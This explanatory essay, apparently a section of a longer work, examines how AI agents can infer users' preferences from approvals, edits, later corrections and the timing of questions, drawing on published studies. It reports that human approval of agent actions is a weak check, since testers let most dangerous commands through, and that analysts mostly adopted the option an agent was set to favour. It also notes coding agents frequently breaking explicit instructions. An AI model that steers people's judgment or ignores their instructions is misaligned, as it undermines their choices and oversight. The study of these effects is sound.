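How much people oversee agents also depends on what is practical. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds of them, so the lower figure doesn't mean that people are happiest with agents on hard tasks.

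Fewer interventions can accompany better work. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without a separate measure of success, fewer approvals are weak evidence of satisfaction. A drop in approvals alongside a rise in interruptions is more consistent with a change in supervision than with greater satisfaction.

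Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32 percent, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent, people already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 percent they had changed the requirements. Luo and colleagues' rule penalises the step before every intervention, so it would sometimes penalise an agent for giving someone enough help to continue alone.

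These categories depend on Claude's reading of the sessions, which Anthropic's researchers couldn't check by hand because of privacy rules. The data also covers only one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Code is unusually easy to test, so people in other fields may be slower to stop approving each step.

### How much an approval reveals

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the approval rate was 97 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

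Most of these commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people weren't reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who didn't know what it was measuring. According to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which it wants people to use instead of manual approval, blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands.

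If people approve 97 percent of harmless commands and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, an approval is only about 1.1 times as likely when the command is harmless, while a refusal is about 4.5 times as likely when it is dangerous. These likelihood ratios are rough because the two rates come from different groups. Testers also have less to lose than people working on their own computers, so the real gap between the rates may be wider.

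Attention also declined during a session. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If they kept refusing 3 percent of harmless commands, they would go from being 5.7 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one to 1.7 times as likely. An assistant should therefore give less weight to the sixtieth answer than to the first, even though the question looks the same.

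ITmedia reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may be wrong more often. Either way, a plan gives the person a chance to express a preference before the work starts.

Even a careful approval may reflect the agent's opinion more than the person's. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the experimenters had randomly assigned to favor one option. The analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time.

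Suppose there were two options and half the analysts naturally preferred each. The result would then fit a group in which 72 percent adopted whatever the agent favored and the rest followed their own preference. In such a group, accepting the agent's suggestion would be weak evidence of preferring it, because people who preferred it would be only about 1.4 times as likely to accept it as people who didn't. Rejecting it would be far stronger evidence of preferring the other option, because only people following their own preference would reject it.

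Using auto-approval has become less informative too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on three of its plans would run in auto mode from August 14, 2026. Someone who lets the agent act alone may therefore never have looked at the setting, whereas before that date they had to choose it.

### Learning from edits

An edit gives more information than an approval because it shows both what the person rejected and what they wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a writing assistant that turns edits into a written description of the user's taste. After each substantial edit, the assistant asks a language model what preference would explain the changes. It then stores the answer, such as "brief, with bullet points", alongside a numerical representation of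 the document.

When a new document arrives, the assistant finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions of the user's preferences into one and adds it to the instructions for the next draft. If the user hardly changes a draft, the assistant takes this as approval and keeps the description it used. Users can also read and correct the description.

Gao and colleagues measured how much editing each draft needed using edit distance, the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. They added this up over 200 documents for each of two tasks.

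| What the assistant uses | Total edits, summaries | Total edits, emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated each round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Descriptions from similar documents (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Learning a user's preferences from similar documents reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73 percent for emails. For summaries, using a single description of the user's preferences for every document was worse than no learning, because the user wanted playful storytelling for news articles and bullet points for encyclopedia pages, and a blend of the two didn't suit either type.

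This user was GPT-4, following a written preference for each type of document. In a small test with three people, the total edit distance was 211 tokens for the assistant's drafts and 98 for drafts based on the true preference. But these people, like GPT-4, were enforcing a preference the researchers had given them. When people edit for themselves, they change the style but also fix mistakes and add new information, and the assistant has to tell these edits apart.

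Edit distance measures effort, which can be a poor guide to how much a change matters. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in an invitation may take one token, but without that change the guests would come on the wrong day. Turning a paragraph into bullet points may take fifty tokens and reflect only a mild preference. Someone who gives up on the draft and writes their own in another window produces no edits.

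The same problem arises with code. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote survived into the versions that users saved to their projects. The rate was 65.0 percent where the agent had written nearly all of the saved code. The researchers point out that the higher rate could mean that the agent's work fitted the request better or that people checked it less.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) trains the model itself on logs of drafts and edits. Gao and colleagues had avoided this because adjusting a model for every user is expensive and may undo its safety testing. The newer method can also learn general preferences from many users' logs. It combines three ways of learning from an edit: imitating the edited text, comparing the draft with the edited version, and treating the amount of editing as a negative reward.

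Imitating the edited version ignores what was wrong with the draft, comparing the two doesn't show how much better the edited version is, and measuring the amount of editing doesn't show what to change. Combining these methods therefore makes sense, but the tests of personalisation again used simulated users. Having people write samples from scratch could avoid some of the guesswork, but *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that this would probably make an assistant less pleasant to use.

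### Feedback in the next message

Most objections to coding agents come after the agent has stopped. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns but pushed back in a later message after 45.7 percent of them. The users were developers who work on public projects and chose to share their logs, so other users may be less demanding.

Whether a message is an objection depends on what came before it. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a classifier instructed to count a message as pushback if it reacts against the agent's work or claims. A question counts if it casts doubt on a choice the agent made. Giving the next step or supplying a fact the agent couldn't have known doesn't count.

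Many corrections reveal little new about a person's preferences. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions. In 38 percent of those breakdowns, the agent had violated an explicit instruction. The developer's correction then mostly repeats the earlier instruction, so an assistant that counted it as independent evidence would become too confident about what the developer wants.

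In another 27 percent of the breakdowns, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44 percent of these cases, or about 12 percent of all the breakdowns, the request had left out something important. A correction that fills such a gap does add information about preferences.

Tang and colleagues count only breakdowns that the developer objected to in the conversation, so they miss developers who quietly reject code or fix it themselves. The logs show a resolution for only 9 percent of the breakdowns, and 91 percent of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the developer.

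Automatic detection can introduce the detector's own preferences. Tang and colleagues' first pass flagged almost 30,000 breakdowns, and a second check removed nearly half of them. In one common error, the language model flagged behaviour that it judged to be bad, although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. After the check, human reviewers agreed with 93 percent of a sample.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 ordinary chatbot conversations as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, or asking for missing information. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and it was rarely praise. Some of the conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, which may inflate the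 figure, though feedback was even more common in the randomly chosen conversations.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, was much worse at finding this feedback in complete conversations than in short excerpts. In excerpts of two user messages and the reply between them, it found 69 percent of the feedback with no false positives. In complete conversations it found only 36 percent, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Newer models may do better, but people also disagreed about some of the labels.

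Liu and colleagues then tested whether the feedback helped with training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests from the logs, either with or without seeing the user's complaint, and smaller models learned from these answers. As a baseline, other copies learned only that an answer had received praise or criticism. Here are the results for one small model, Vicuna-7B, trained on data from one of the two sources:

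| Training data | Score on short questions | Score on long, detailed requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Old answers marked as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the criticism gave the best result on short questions and the worst on detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because a model trained to guess what people left unstated follows clear instructions less closely, but they didn't test that. On the detailed questions, learning from a stronger model's answers to random questions worked best, so the feedback added nothing.

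Praise was an especially doubtful signal. In one of the two sources, many of the praised answers complied with attempts to get harmful content from the model. The praise was presumably sincere, but a developer wouldn't want to train on it. The researchers also assumed that each message referred to the latest reply, although people sometimes return to an earlier one. This is the same problem as reaction delay, but measured in conversation turns instead of seconds.

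### When the agent should ask

An agent can ask what a person wants before it is corrected. In the side-door example, the rug robot did best by waiting to ask until the answer mattered. On a long task, however, an agent that waits may already have done work that depends on the answer.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how a late answer affects an agent's chance of success. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions. In some tasks this was the goal (what the agent should produce), and in others it was an input (which data to use). They then supplied the information in a message after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions it normally needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the information themselves, so the results don't depend on how well they ask questions. Success was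 scored as the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| When the information arrives | Goal, short tool-use tasks | Input, short tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10 percent | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 50 percent | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 90 percent | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
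| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In the short tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through lost most of the benefit. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring.

Gulati and colleagues explain this with the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information, which they call commitment, C(t). The value of an answer at time t is then at most

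V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

If 60 percent of the work so far depends on the goal and the agent can't undo that work, a late answer can recover at most 40 percent of the original benefit.

They also conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but only some of their data supports this. The clearest case is input information supplied 90 percent of the way through a task, which scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 for no answer. That result covers only 28 combinations of task and model, so the difference amounts to about two of them. In code repair, even very late answers helped a lot, possibly because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. A third set of tasks, modelled on office work, was so hard that timing barely affected success.

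Late answers also wasted work. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0 to 22 percent as the answer came later. In code repair, the number of such actions rose from about 1 to about 10. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration, so these are upper estimates.

In a separate test, agents built on three models could ask questions at any point. The GPT-5.2 agent asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent asked in 23 percent, on average at the halfway point, and the Gemini 3 Flash agent never asked. On average, the questions came too late to help much with a missing goal. But this test used the office tasks, where timing had made little difference, so it doesn't show that asking late hurt these agents. Newer models have since replaced all three.

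Anthropic found that in everyday use, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13 percent). Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

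### The same correction at three moments

Suppose someone asks an agent to turn fifty customer interviews into a report. The agent plans one chapter per customer, but the person would rather have one per topic. They might write "Group it by topic instead" after seeing the plan, halfway through the work, or after delivery.

Grouping by topic has a value of 4 to someone who cares a lot about the structure and 1 to someone with a mild preference. Changing the structure means waiting while the agent redoes its work. The wait subtracts 0 from that value after the plan, 1.5 halfway through and 3 after delivery. Each person notices the structure only at the moment being considered, and β is 1.

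| When the person notices | Probability of the correction, cares a lot | Probability of the correction, mild preference | Ratio for "cares a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the plan | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| Halfway through | 0.92 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| After delivery | 0.73 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

Correcting an agent after it presents its plan takes so little effort that even people with a mild preference usually do it. Most of them put up with the structure they got once the work is delivered. A correction sent after delivery is therefore the strongest evidence of how much the person cares, but acting on it wastes the most work.

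The order is reversed for silence, which is stronger evidence at the plan stage than after delivery. If a person reads the plan and doesn't object, their silence favors a mild preference over a strong one by about 15 to 1. Silence after delivery favors it by only 3.3 to 1, because some people who care a lot stay silent to avoid waiting for a new version.

The halfway message also needs more interpretation than the others. The person may have seen only the first few chapters, and "it" could refer to the chapter on the screen or to the whole report. The agent should probably check before it reorganises everything.

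A person who approves the plan and then objects to the report may have wanted topics all along but not read the plan properly, or may have had no opinion until they saw fifty chapters. Suppose half of people want topics from the start, and 30 percent of those approve the wrong plan by oversight. The other half have no opinion at first and approve the plan, but 20 percent of them want topics once they see the report. If everyone who wants topics speaks up after delivery, there is a 60 percent chance that someone who approved the plan and then objected wanted topics all along.

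If it was an oversight, the agent could put the question about structure at the top of its next plan. If the person formed the preference only on seeing the report, a clearer plan wouldn't have helped, and the agent would do better to show them a sample chapter before writing the rest.
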